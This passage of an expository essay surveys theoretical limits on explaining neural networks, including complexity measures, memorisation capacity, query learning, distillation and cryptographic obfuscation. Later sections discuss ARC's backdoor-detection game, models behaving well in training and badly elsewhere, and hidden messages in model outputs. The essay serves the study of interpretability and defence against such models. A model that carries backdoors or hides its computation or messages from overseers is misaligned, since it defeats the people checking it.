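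For a single input, this is a weak limit. A program can always print the answer in full, so $C(y \mid x)$ is never much more than the answer's length. If a chatbot writes 3,000 characters, the minimum explanation length set by the theorem is at most about 24,000 bits, which is no longer than the text itself. Suzuki and Wang add that an explanation of the whole model must be at least as long as the one for any single input, but this only raises the minimum to about the length of one answer.

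The same proof gives a much stronger limit when a single explanation must account for the model's answers to many questions. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) tests models on biographies of invented people, whose randomly chosen attributes amount to about 47.6 bits per person. If a model has learned these attributes for a million people and states them all with certainty, a completely faithful explanation needs at least about 47.6 million bits.

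Other tasks need not make the explanation long. If the answers are coin tosses, a good model gives each outcome a probability of one half. Its surprise then accounts for all the complexity, and the explanation can be very short. If the answers are sums, a short program produces them all, so $C$ is small. The explanation is long only when the model predicts the answers well and no short program produces them. Suzuki and Wang concede that in practice nobody can calculate how complex a real environment is in this sense. They hypothesize that language is complex, because no program wrote good text before large language models did.

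The theorem covers only completely faithful explanations, but the same inequality applies to a simplified model. If an explanation leaves out half of the million biographies, the model it describes can predict those people's attributes no better than chance, and its total surprisal on them is about 23.8 million bits. Allowing errors therefore shortens the explanation by roughly as many bits as it adds in surprisal.

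Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume explanations are always incomplete. This is reasonable if a person has to read them, but it doesn't rule out algorithmic understanding, which doesn't require explanations to be short.

### Is the valuable part the unexplainable part?

Cheng accepts Rao's theorem as proof of a trade-off between explainability and capability, and makes the stronger claim that a model's valuable capabilities are exactly those that no set of readable rules can capture. Besides the comparison with expert systems, Cheng argues that skills depend on many variables that continuously affect one another, while rules are discrete. Cheng therefore considers the obstacle structural, not just a matter of the explanation's length.

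But a network on a digital computer is already discrete. It consists of a finite list of bits and a finite set of rules for combining them, and a book containing both would describe it completely. The book would be too long for anyone to absorb, but Cheng considers that kind of obstacle superficial.

Cheng also argues that another machine can't provide the explanation, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a model from fully describing itself and a larger model would itself need explaining. However, Gödel's theorem is about which statements a formal system can prove. It doesn't rule out self-description, since writing a program that prints its own complete text is a standard exercise. The larger model would need explaining only if we had to understand it before using its results, and we don't have to if its explanation comes with a proof that a simple program can check.

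The results on length don't support Cheng's claim that the valuable capabilities are the ones that can't be explained, either. Researchers have explained the method of adding on a circle, which lets a network add pairs of numbers it has never seen. An arbitrary number that a model has memorised can't be shortened, but it may be worthless. If anything, the theorems suggest the reverse of Cheng's claim, because a capability that extends to new inputs must use some pattern, and patterns make short descriptions possible. Still, Cheng could be right, for a different reason, that people will never have a full set of rules. The patterns in a language could be too numerous for anyone to read a complete list of them.

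### Structure and noise

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't distinguish patterns from arbitrary detail. A measure called sophistication, which Moshe Koppel introduced in the 1980s, does. It describes a string $x$ in two parts, a set $S$ of strings that share its regularities and the position of $x$ within that set. The sophistication of $x$ is the complexity of the simplest set for which this description is about as short as possible:

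$$\mathrm{soph}_c(x) = \min\{K(S) : x \in S,\ K(S) + \log_2|S| \le K(x) + c\}.$$

The constant $c$ is the maximum number of wasted bits allowed. The bits that describe $S$ are the structure, and the $\log_2|S|$ bits for the position within $S$ are the noise.

For a record of a million coin tosses, the simplest suitable set contains every string of a million bits. That set takes only a few bits to describe, so the record's sophistication is close to zero and nearly all of its million bits are noise. A string of a million ones also has very low sophistication, because it has hardly any complexity of either kind. The data on a million invented people are mostly noise too. Describing the set by listing the attributes and their permitted values takes perhaps tens of thousands of bits, while specifying the particular people takes 47.6 million.

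Which of these bits an explanation must contain depends on the questions it has to answer. The structure is enough to estimate how many of the people were born in March, but not to say when a particular person was born. Full understanding covers all of a network's behaviour, so it needs the noise as well. A plain list of the noise is enough, because there is no reason behind each entry's value and so nothing more to understand about it.

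Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, use a similar division to judge explanations. They add the length of an explanation to the number of bits needed to correct it, as surprise accounting does in a different way. They then fix a tolerance for errors and look for the shortest explanation within it. The tolerance applies to every component the explanation covers, so an explanation that gets the final outputs right for the wrong reasons doesn't pass.

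Sophistication is hard to use in practice. No program can compute it, and changing $c$ can change its value a great deal. Like Kolmogorov complexity, it ignores running time. The sophistication of the addition network's weights is at most about 80,000 bits, the length of the training script, however long the script takes to run. An observer with little time might still see only noise in those weights. Some strings have a sophistication almost as large as their length, so noise is not always the larger part. Nobody knows how the weights of a large language model divide between structure and noise.

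### How many bits a parameter holds

Researchers have measured how many arbitrary facts a network can store. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found that language models store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter if they see each fact 1,000 times in training. The figure is about 1 bit with 100 exposures, according to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026).

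Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used uniformly random data, which contain no pattern that a model could use instead of memorising. They trained hundreds of transformers with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters. The amount a model memorised rose with the amount of data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter for models in the GPT family. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to small transformers with random labels and found 0.78 bits per parameter. These figures depend on the architecture, the data and the length of training.

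Language models store far fewer bits of knowledge per parameter than the 16 bits a parameter usually takes up. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding the weights to 8 bits left the stored knowledge intact, so at least half of the bits in a 16-bit weight are unnecessary for storing facts. Rounding to 4 bits reduced the stored knowledge to 0.7 bits per parameter.

A billion-parameter model would hold 2 billion bits at Allen-Zhu and Li's rate and 3.6 billion at Morris and colleagues'. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person reading nonstop at 238 words a minute would read about 4 billion bits in a year.

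| What the person reads | Length | Without stopping | Eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored facts, at 2 bits per parameter | 2 billion bits | 6 months | 1.5 years |
| Stored facts, at 3.6 bits per parameter | 3.6 billion bits | 11 months | 2.7 years |
| All the weights, at 16 bits each | 16 billion bits | 4 years | 12 years |

These times are optimistic. They are based on about 7 bits per character, but ordinary English is so predictable that each character conveys only about one bit of new information. Reading 2 billion bits of facts in ordinary prose without stopping would take about three and a half years, and reading 3.6 billion bits would take more than six. The reader wouldn't necessarily remember them, either. The record for reciting pi is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

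A model that has learned from ordinary text may hold fewer arbitrary facts than its capacity allows. But if its memory is full of unrelated facts, the counting argument applies to them directly, so no complete explanation of the model in any language can be much shorter than the facts themselves.

### More features than neurons

Networks also have to compute with what they store. Superposition lets a layer hold more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. A space of $n$ dimensions can have only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but it can have far more that are nearly perpendicular. With 10,000 neurons, a layer can fit over 70 billion directions with no two having a cosine above 0.1 (perpendicular directions have a cosine of zero). Features interfere little with one another if only a few are active at a time.

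Computing new features in superposition takes many more neurons than representing them. In 2024, Micah Adler and Nir Shavit proved a limit for several families of tasks, such as rearranging $m$ features into a given order. There are $m!$ possible orders, and each needs different weights, so the weights must contain at least $\log_2(m!)$ bits, or roughly $m\log_2 m$. At a fixed number of bits per weight, $n$ neurons can therefore compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features. For example, a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 weights with 16 bits each contains 1.6 billion bits, enough to specify any order of at most about 65 million features. The limit applies to typical orders, since a simple one such as a complete reversal takes few bits to specify.

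Networks can come fairly close to this limit. Kaarel Hänni and colleagues showed in 2024 how a network of width $d$ can simulate a logic circuit about $d^{1.5}$ gates wide, if few features are active at once. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network 10,000 neurons wide can simulate a circuit about a million gates wide. Adler and Shavit's construction for combining pairs of features with "and" comes within logarithmic factors of their lower bound.

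An explanation in terms of features can be longer than the network. A list of a million directions in a layer of 10,000 neurons contains 10 billion numbers, 100 times as many as the grid of weights. The list may still be useful because someone can study one feature at a time.

### Facts and mechanisms

The number of bits of an explanation that someone has shows very little about how much of the network they understand. Suppose a model stores 2 billion bits of facts, and describing the mechanisms that retrieve and combine them takes another million bits. An analyst who had all the facts but none of the mechanisms would have 99.95% of the explanation by length, yet couldn't say how the model answers any question.

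Errors in the two parts also have different consequences. Leaving one person's date of birth out of the explanation makes it wrong about that person, while a mistake about how the model looks up dates could make it wrong about everyone. An analyst can often copy even a long list of facts from the training data or get it by questioning the model, but may need years to find a mechanism that takes little space to describe.

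Researchers studying models' knowledge already separate storage from use to some extent. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* uses different tests to measure knowledge capacity and the ability to manipulate knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models divided into 32 specialised parts, or experts, have a capacity only 1.3 times lower than that of ordinary models, even though they use just 8.8% of their parameters when they run. The amount such a model stores therefore depends on nearly all its parameters, including the many that a given forward pass doesn't use.

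Memorised facts can't always be cleanly separated from mechanisms. A model may store a city's country as a separate fact or infer it from other things it has learned, and its answers alone may not show which. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise until their capacity is full, then memorise less as they begin to generalise. More training data can therefore replace some memorised facts with a mechanism, which shortens the explanation but may make it harder to find.

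## What can an observer with little time or access learn?

An observer may have all the information needed for a complete explanation but too little time to use it, or may not have the weights.

### Present but out of reach

A permutation of the $n$-bit strings sends different strings to different $n$-bit strings, so its output determines its input. The permutation is one-way if it is easy to compute but hard to reverse, meaning that every polynomial-time algorithm's probability of recovering a random input from its output eventually falls below $1/n^c$ for every $c$. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition in which this holds even if the algorithm receives a polynomially long string of advice for each $n$. Modern cryptography relies on one-way functions, although nobody has proved that they exist. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

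Suppose a network's weights contain the output of such a permutation. The weights then determine the input, and an observer with unlimited time could find it by trying all $2^n$ strings. A polynomial-time observer would almost certainly fail to find it, even though the input is only $n$ bits long and anyone given it could confirm it by computing the permutation once.

Shannon's information theory doesn't account for the computation that prediction requires. If $X$ is a random input and $Y$ its output, predicting $Y$ and then $X$ involves the same total uncertainty as predicting $X$ and then $Y$. Finzi and colleagues prove that for polynomial-time observers, predicting $Y$ first involves more total uncertainty, by an amount that grows faster than $\log n$. They also trained transformers on eight steps of rule 30, a cellular automaton that Wolfram regards as irreducible. The models predicted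 the later state from the earlier one as well as is theoretically possible, but consistently fell short of the theoretical limit when predicting the earlier state from the later one.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of models that the observer is able to use. Let $f[x](y)$ be the probability that a model $f$ gives to $y$ after seeing $x$, and $f[\varnothing](y)$ the probability it gives without seeing anything. The $\mathcal{V}$-information from $X$ to $Y$ is

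$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](y)\big] - \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big].$$

Each term is the lowest average surprisal that any model in the family can reach, so the difference is how much seeing $X$ lowers it. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible model, the difference is Shannon's mutual information.

For example, let $X$ be two random bits and $Y$ their XOR. The Shannon information between $X$ and $Y$ is one bit, because $X$ determines $Y$. But the $\mathcal{V}$-information is zero if the observer can only use logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, because no choice of weights predicts $Y$ better than a constant probability of one half. If a hidden layer first computes the XOR, the same observer can get the full bit from that layer's output.

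Computation has therefore increased the usable information. It can't increase Shannon information, since $I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$ for any function $t$, by the data processing inequality. Interpretability researchers use linear probes to read features off a layer's activations with a weighted sum. So a probe may fail on one layer and succeed on the next, even though the later layer contains nothing that wasn't already implicit in the earlier one.

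Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, from which a reader can learn almost nothing until someone decrypts it. The example depends on the choice of $\mathcal{V}$. For a fixed key, a short, fast program with the key written into it can decrypt every message, so if $\mathcal{V}$ contained all fast programs, the encrypted messages would count as fully usable. The formula uses the best model in $\mathcal{V}$ and doesn't count the work of finding it.

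### Structure for an observer in a hurry

Finzi and colleagues also count the length of the model. For random data $X$ and a time limit $T$, they consider all programs $P$ that can assign probabilities to the data, and generate similar data, within that time. The best program $P^*$ minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big],$$

where $|P|$ is the program's length in bits. The length of $P^*$ is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure that an observer with that much time can extract. The second term, at $P^*$, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random. The division resembles the one in sophistication, but with a limit on running time.

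A pseudorandom generator can expand a 1,000-bit key into a million bits. An observer with unlimited time can describe the output in about 1,000 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a polynomial-time observer, the output's time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and its epiplexity is close to a small constant. To that observer, the generator has added about 999,000 bits of apparent randomness and almost no structure.

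Computation can also create structure. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a cellular automaton, using three rules that are equally short to write down. The models quickly learned the regular pattern that rule 15 produces, so both measures were low. They made no progress on rule 30, where everything looked random. They improved slowly and steadily on rule 54, where the epiplexity was high.

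Rule 54 also shows that less time can require a longer explanation. As models that predicted the final state directly received more computing power, their epiplexity rose, probably because they learned more of the patterns that move through the row and collide. Above a certain computing budget, models that worked through the intermediate states did better, and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. These models could apply the rule repeatedly, so they did not need to learn the patterns. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests that explanations might reflect this trade-off. Explaining AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, might take a series of programs, from a short one that reruns the training to longer ones that take less time.

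On natural data, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small photographs. The photographs contained the most information in total, but over 99% of it was unpredictable detail such as exact pixel values. Models that saw the final position of a chess game before its moves extracted more structure than models that saw the moves first, and were later better at judging who was ahead.

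These figures are estimates, because nobody can search through all programs. Finzi and colleagues searched only among neural networks and estimated how much information training had put into each one. Their simpler method adds up how far the loss was above its final value during training. If the loss averaged 0.5 bits per token above its final value over a million tokens, the estimate is 500,000 bits. Such estimates aren't rigorous bounds, and they are typically several times larger than those from a slower method that produces an actual code for the network.

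Epiplexity is also a property of data, so it doesn't give the length of an explanation of a particular network. A network may not have learned all the structure in its training data, or it may compute the right answers in a needlessly complicated way.

### What queries reveal

Someone who can only run a ReLU network may still be able to reconstruct its function if the network has a single hidden layer. The output changes at a constant rate along a straight line through the input space until a neuron switches on or off. The observer can measure how the output responds to each input variable just before and just after this point. The difference gives that neuron's weights up to a common factor.

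With $d$ inputs and $k$ hidden neurons, a line through the input space crosses at most $k + 1$ stretches on which the network is linear. Each stretch takes $d + 1$ queries, for a total of at most $(k+1)(d+1)$, plus the queries needed to find the switching points between stretches. For 100 inputs and 50 neurons, $(k+1)(d+1)$ is 5,151, about as many as the network has parameters. This count assumes exact outputs and switching points that are not too close together. In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) cite a 2021 algorithm that learns any network with one hidden layer from queries in polynomial time.

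Recovering the function doesn't always recover the mechanism. The network from the first section computes the larger of $a$ and $b$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-b)$. The output's rates of change with respect to $a$ and $b$ switch from (0, 1) to (1, 0) when $a$ becomes larger than $b$, and the difference, (1, −1), gives the weights of the first neuron. The other two neurons' combined contribution is always $b$, so no query can show whether the network contains them.

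For deeper networks, even learning the function the network computes can be hard. Chen and colleagues ask only for a function that is close to the network on average over normally distributed inputs.

| What the observer sees | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers | Deeper networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs on random inputs | Fast methods known only under extra conditions | Hard | Hard |
| Outputs on inputs of the observer's choice | Polynomial time | Left open | Hard from some fixed depth |

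The hardness results for random inputs assume that no fast algorithm can recover a secret from many rounded linear equations. Chen and colleagues prove hardness without this assumption for methods that use only approximate averages over the data, which include almost all known methods with guarantees. Their result for chosen inputs holds if either of two standard cryptographic assumptions is true. Chen and colleagues don't know the exact network depth at which queries stop being enough. Finding it seems to require knowing how shallow a circuit can be and still compute a pseudorandom function, which is a longstanding open question.

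All these results concern networks that grow with the number of inputs. If the network's size and the permitted error are fixed, and the neurons have no bias terms, an earlier algorithm learns networks of any depth from random samples in time polynomial in the number of inputs.

### Extracting a simpler model from the weights

An observer who has a network's weights already has the function it computes, but may want it in a simpler form. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) compares finding such a form, called distillation, with learning from data. In both cases the goal is a model $g$ of a chosen simple type that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, disagrees with the original $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. Both the learner and the distiller receive random inputs, but the learner also receives the value of $f$ on each, while the distiller receives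 $f$ itself, for example as a list of weights. Distillation is never harder than learning, since the distiller can run $f$ to get the same values.

Distilling a network can be far easier than learning the same function from data. Take a function of 100 bits that depends on only ten of them, like the circuit in the first section. Theorists conjecture that learning such a function from noisy data takes on the order of $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, operations. A distiller can find two inputs with different outputs and repeatedly halve the set of bits on which they differ, keeping the outputs different, as in the search for a quasi-minimal circuit. This isolates one bit that matters in about seven runs of the network. Ignoring constant factors, a few thousand runs are enough to find all ten bits and tabulate the function. This relies on knowing in advance that only ten bits matter. Otherwise, proving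 that the other 90 never matter could still take very long.

That method only runs the network. Boix-Adserà also gives one that uses its internal activations, for networks that have learned a decision tree. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one input bit, and the answers lead to a leaf that holds the output. Finding the smallest tree is NP-hard even with queries. Boix-Adserà's method assumes that the network represents every partial path through the tree linearly. If $\varphi(x)$ is the list of activations on input $x$, then for each path, such as "bit 3 is on and bit 7 is off", there must be a list of coefficients $w$ of limited size such that

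$$w \cdot \varphi(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \text{ follows the path} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The algorithm starts with the empty path and extends it one question at a time. It tests each extension with a linear probe and drops those that the activations don't represent. It then assembles the best tree from the remaining paths. The search stays small because activations of limited size can represent only a limited number of paths with small coefficients. For uniformly random inputs, the running time is polynomial in the size of the tree, the number of inputs and neurons, the size of the coefficients and activations, and $1/\varepsilon$.

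Boix-Adserà tested the method on networks trained to compute random trees over 100 bits. For trees five questions deep, about 2.5 billion paths are possible. With about 540,000 probes, or 0.02% of the number of possible paths, the extracted tree agreed with the true one on all tested inputs for four of the five networks and on 97% for the other. With about 8,000 probes, the trees agreed on 69% to 81% of tested inputs.

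The number of samples is rarely the obstacle. If every model of one type can be approximated arbitrarily well by models of another type, distillation needs on the order of $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ samples, however complicated the two types are. For $\varepsilon = \delta = 1\%$, this is a few hundred, up to a constant factor. But the theorem doesn't provide a fast algorithm, and the experiments used networks known to contain a small tree. Nobody knows a comparably simple form for a language model as a whole.

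### Obfuscation

Cryptography limits what any general method can learn from finished weights. An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient randomised algorithm that rewrites a circuit of logic gates without changing its behaviour. If two circuits have the same size and behaviour, a polynomial-time observer who sees a rewritten version of one can guess which it came from at most negligibly better than chance. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai proved in 2021 that such algorithms exist if certain well-studied problems are hard, such as solving large systems of slightly noisy linear equations.

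Two circuits can compute the same function by entirely different methods. After obfuscation, no fast analysis can reliably tell which method the original used. ReLU networks can simulate logic gates, so the same limit applies to any analysis meant to work on every network.

Questions about behaviour can become just as hard. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, a 2024 ARC paper by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, studies a game about backdoors, which are changes to a function that alter its answer on a trigger input. An attacker chooses a function, and then a trigger is chosen at random. The attacker then chooses a second function that differs from the first on the trigger, but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall. A defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must decide which. If one-way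 functions and indistinguishability obfuscators exist, no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing against every attacker who uses polynomial-size circuits. This holds even though the defender has the complete circuit and, when there is a backdoor, its trigger.

The definition of indistinguishability obfuscation only compares circuits of the same size and input-output behaviour. It implies that a fast observer can learn from an obfuscated circuit only what they could also work out from any equivalent circuit of the original's size. If just one circuit of some size had a certain behaviour, an obfuscator could leave it unchanged and still satisfy the definition. The ARC researcher, like many others, describes indistinguishability obfuscation more strongly, as a guarantee that nobody can learn anything from the code beyond its input-output behaviour. Boaz Barak and colleagues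 proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can achieve this stronger guarantee for all programs.

An obfuscated circuit still has a complete explanation of where it came from, namely the original circuit and the obfuscator's random choices. Anyone who has both can easily check this explanation by rerunning the obfuscator and comparing the results, but a polynomial-time observer can't in general find it from the obfuscated circuit alone.

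### Learning as a defence

The defender in the backdoor game does better if the possible functions are simple enough to learn. The defender can draw a small random sample of inputs, run the given function on them and learn a new function from the results. The sample will rarely contain an input on which the attacker changed the answer, so the new function will usually give the original answer on the trigger. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the learned functions. If the vote disagrees with the given function, there is probably a backdoor.

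Christiano and colleagues prove that, with unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\big(\tfrac12,\; 1 - \Theta(v\varepsilon)\big).$$

Here $v$ is the VC dimension of the class of functions, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of answers, and $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". If $v$ is 1,000 and the attacker may change one answer in a million, the defender fails, up to that factor, once in a thousand games. If a polynomial-time algorithm can learn the class, a polynomial-time defence also exists.

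Looking at the mechanism can be quicker than learning. Suppose the functions are decision trees with 1,000 leaves, and the attacker may change at most one answer in $2^{40}$. A leaf at depth $\ell$ receives a fraction $2^{-\ell}$ of all inputs. The change can be this rare only if the trigger reaches leaves in the original and altered trees whose depths add up to at least 40, so at least one of those leaves has depth 20 or more. In the original tree, fewer than one random input in 1,000 reaches a leaf that deep. The defender can run the given tree once on the input and raise the alarm if the leaf it reaches is 20 or more questions deep.

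Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for a model that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere. They are less confident in learning as a defence against such a model than against a backdoor. The inputs on which the model misbehaves are not chosen at random, and if learning produced the bad behaviour, learning the function again might reproduce it. They would prefer defences that use the model's mechanism, but have few examples.

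### Watching the training

ARC's main reply to obfuscation is to observe a network during training. ARC plans to record each new piece of structure as it enters the weights, and to give this record as advice to an algorithm that estimates the network's behaviour. The "train and explain" form of the matching sampling principle is based on this idea. In the backdoor game, a defender with the secret key that the attacker used to build the function could easily detect the trigger. Christiano and colleagues hope that the training process and its data might similarly help reveal structure that is hidden in the finished weights.

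The plan is plausible, but nobody has shown that it works. The ARC researcher reports that the organisation doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind. The plan also requires access to the whole training process, so it can't help someone who receives only the finished weights. Even a complete record of training may be as hard to interpret as the weights, since each step changes many weights slightly.

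It may also be unnecessary, if ordinary training never produces obfuscated computation. Christiano and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce anything like the circuits in their proof, but find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in an informal sense. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, raises a similar doubt about secret messages in a model's outputs. Cryptographically strong methods of hiding them usually need deeper circuits than a language model has, and it is unclear whether training would favour such methods. The agenda also lists Christiano and colleagues' open problem of finding a natural class of functions with a fast defence against backdoors but no fast learning algorithm.

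The rule 30 experiments provide a little evidence. Transformers learned to compute eight steps of the rule, so ordinary training can produce a network that is probably hard to run in reverse. The network's method could still be plain, so this isn't obfuscation. Finzi and colleagues wrote out a simple program that a transformer could use to do the same computation. When the task was to jump 48 steps ahead, training made no progress. If gradual training usually fails on functions that look random, it may also rarely find computations as scrambled as those in the cryptographic proofs. However, experiments on one cellular automaton are far too little evidence to establish that.

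## Must surprising behaviour have a short explanation?

ARC's plan to record structure as it enters a network's weights assumes that there is structure to record. If some networks behave well for no reason that anyone could write down, nobody can fully understand them, however much computation they use. ARC believes this doesn't happen, based on an informal principle from pure mathematics.

### Coincidences in mathematics

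In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2023) puts forward a no-coincidence principle: if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, mathematicians believe that every digit appears equally often in π, although nobody has even ruled out that all its digits are 0 or 1 from some point on. Gowers argues that any bias would need a reason, and that almost every reason he can imagine would have made the bias obvious within the first million digits.

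Some apparent coincidences turn out to have a reason. The number $e^{\pi\sqrt{163}}$ is 262537412640768743.99999999999925…, very nearly a whole number, because it is the sum of a series whose first two terms are the whole numbers $640320^3$ and 744 and whose other terms are tiny.

Nobody can prove the general principle. In *Opinion 90*, Doron Zeilberger calls it an "unproved and unprovable" belief that most mathematicians take for granted. Gowers limits a closely related principle to sufficiently natural statements, and a list of a billion trained weights is not natural in his sense. But a trained network's low error is a striking coincidence, because random weights would almost never achieve it, so ARC needs a version of the principle that covers arbitrary objects.

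### The conjecture

In February 2025, Eric Neyman stated such a version in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns circuits, meaning fixed arrangements of logic gates. A circuit is reversible if each gate has as many outputs as inputs and never gives the same output for two different inputs. Such a circuit can run backwards, so it permutes the possible strings of bits.

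Let $C$ be a reversible circuit with $3n$ input bits and $3n$ output bits. It has the property $P(C)$ (unrelated to the class P) if no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm $V$, the verifier, which receives $C$ and an advice string $s$ and meets two conditions:

- For every $C$ with property $P$, there is an $s$ of length polynomial in the size of $C$ such that $V(C, s) = 1$.
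- For 99% of random reversible circuits $C$, no such $s$ exists.

A random circuit here has $n^2$ layers of $n$ gates each, wired at random. Each gate acts on three bits and is equally likely to be any of the $8! = 40{,}320$ permutations of the eight three-bit strings.

A circuit that flips every bit has property $P$, because an input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ ones. The advice can simply be that the circuit always flips the last bit. For other circuits, the advice could be longer than the circuit itself, though ARC expects a length roughly proportional to the circuit's size to be enough.

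### How surprising is the property?

Theorists conjecture that no efficient algorithm can distinguish deep enough random reversible circuits from truly random permutations, so we can estimate how often $P$ holds by treating $C$ as a random permutation. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros, and each has a chance of about $2^{-n}$ of giving an output that does too. These chances are nearly independent, so the probability that it never happens is about

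$$(1 - 2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n = 10$, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and we would expect about 1,024 of their outputs to end in ten zeros too. The probability that none does is about $10^{-445}$.

Property $P$ is much more common than this estimate suggests, because some circuits have it for a reason. One gate in 35 either passes on a given bit unchanged or flips it, whatever the other two bits are. With $n = 10$, the probability that one of the last ten bits goes through all 100 layers in this way and comes out flipped is about $10^{-154}$, which is about $10^{291}$ times the estimated probability of having $P$ by pure luck. Neyman reports that small circuits drawn at random from those with property $P$ had very obvious structure.

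But the conjecture covers every circuit with the property $P$, including the rarest. Specifying one of the random circuits with $n = 10$ takes about 21,000 bits, so there are about $2^{21{,}000}$ of them, and a vast number should have $P$ by chance. With $n = 17$, specifying a circuit takes about 112,000 bits, but the probability that a circuit has $P$ by chance is about $2^{-189{,}000}$, so we should expect none to have it by chance. ARC chose $P$ because $2^n$ eventually exceeds the number of bits needed to specify any polynomial-size circuit as $n$ grows. Experiments with small circuits are therefore weak evidence for the conjecture.

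### Formulations that failed

ARC first considered circuits with a single output bit and the property that this bit is always 1. Many deep random circuits lose information from layer to layer until the output no longer depends on the input, so a constant output isn't surprising. The verifier could also ignore the advice and run the circuit on 20 random inputs, since a random function would output 1 on all of them only about one time in a million.

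The next version used circuits with $2n$ inputs and $n$ outputs that never output all zeros. Sampling can't practically detect this property, because even a random function would need about $2^n$ runs to output all zeros. But random circuits still lost information, so ARC switched to reversible circuits, which can't lose any.

The choice of gates also matters. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1, so a circuit made only of Toffoli gates leaves an all-zero input unchanged. None of these circuits has property $P$, so for them a verifier that rejected everything would satisfy the conjecture. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) avoids this problem by using all 40,320 gates in its random circuits. ARC accepts that some other trivial verifier might exist, and would revise the conjecture if so.

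### Why 99% and not 100%?

If the verifier had to reject every circuit without property $P$, any advice it accepted would be a short proof that $C$ has $P$. Deciding whether a circuit has $P$ is coNP-hard, so the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC, like most theorists, believes to be false.

The proof of hardness starts from an ordinary circuit $D$ with $n$ input bits and one output bit. The question whether $D$ ever outputs 1 is NP-complete. Split the $3n$ bits of a new circuit $C'$ into three blocks of $n$ bits, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and let

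$$C'(x, y, z) = \begin{cases} (x, y, z) & \text{if } D(x) = 1 \\ (x, y, \bar z) & \text{if } D(x) = 0, \end{cases}$$

where $\bar z$ is $z$ with every bit flipped. Applying $C'$ twice restores the input, so it is reversible. On an input ending in $n$ zeros, $z$ is all zeros, and the output also ends in $n$ zeros exactly when $D(x) = 1$. So $C'$ has property $P$ exactly when $D$ is unsatisfiable, meaning that it never outputs 1. (A footnote in ARC's post has "satisfiable", which is a slip, since coNP-hardness requires the opposite.)

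These circuits don't refute the conjecture. They have a recognisable layout that random circuits almost never have, so a verifier can accept all of them, whether or not $D$ is satisfiable.

Accepted advice is therefore weaker than a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves the first $n$ bits alone and scrambles the other $2n$ with no visible pattern. Only $2^n$ settings of the scrambled bits end in $n$ zeros, so we would expect one of them to produce an output that also ends in $n$ zeros, and the probability that none does is about $1/e$, or 37%. The verifier must accept the circuits that have the property, but may be unable to distinguish them from the rest. It can accept every circuit that leaves the first $n$ bits alone, because such circuits are rare, but about 63% of them would lack the property. Advice pointing out that a circuit leaves these bits alone explains why the property is not surprising,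 but does not prove that it holds.

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) describes a way to reduce such errors. Deciding whether $V$ can wrongly accept a circuit $C$ is in NP, because the accepted advice and one input that violates $P$ are enough to confirm it. Deciding whether a circuit lacks $P$ is NP-complete, so there is an efficient translation $f$ such that $f(C)$ lacks $P$ exactly when $V$ can wrongly accept $C$. A stricter verifier requires acceptable advice for both $C$ and $f(C)$. Every circuit with $P$ still passes, because its translation also has $P$, but a wrongly accepted circuit fails if there is no acceptable advice for its translation. If this step is repeated and each round removes at least a tenth of the remaining errors, 88 rounds are enough to reduce them from one in a hundred to one in a million.

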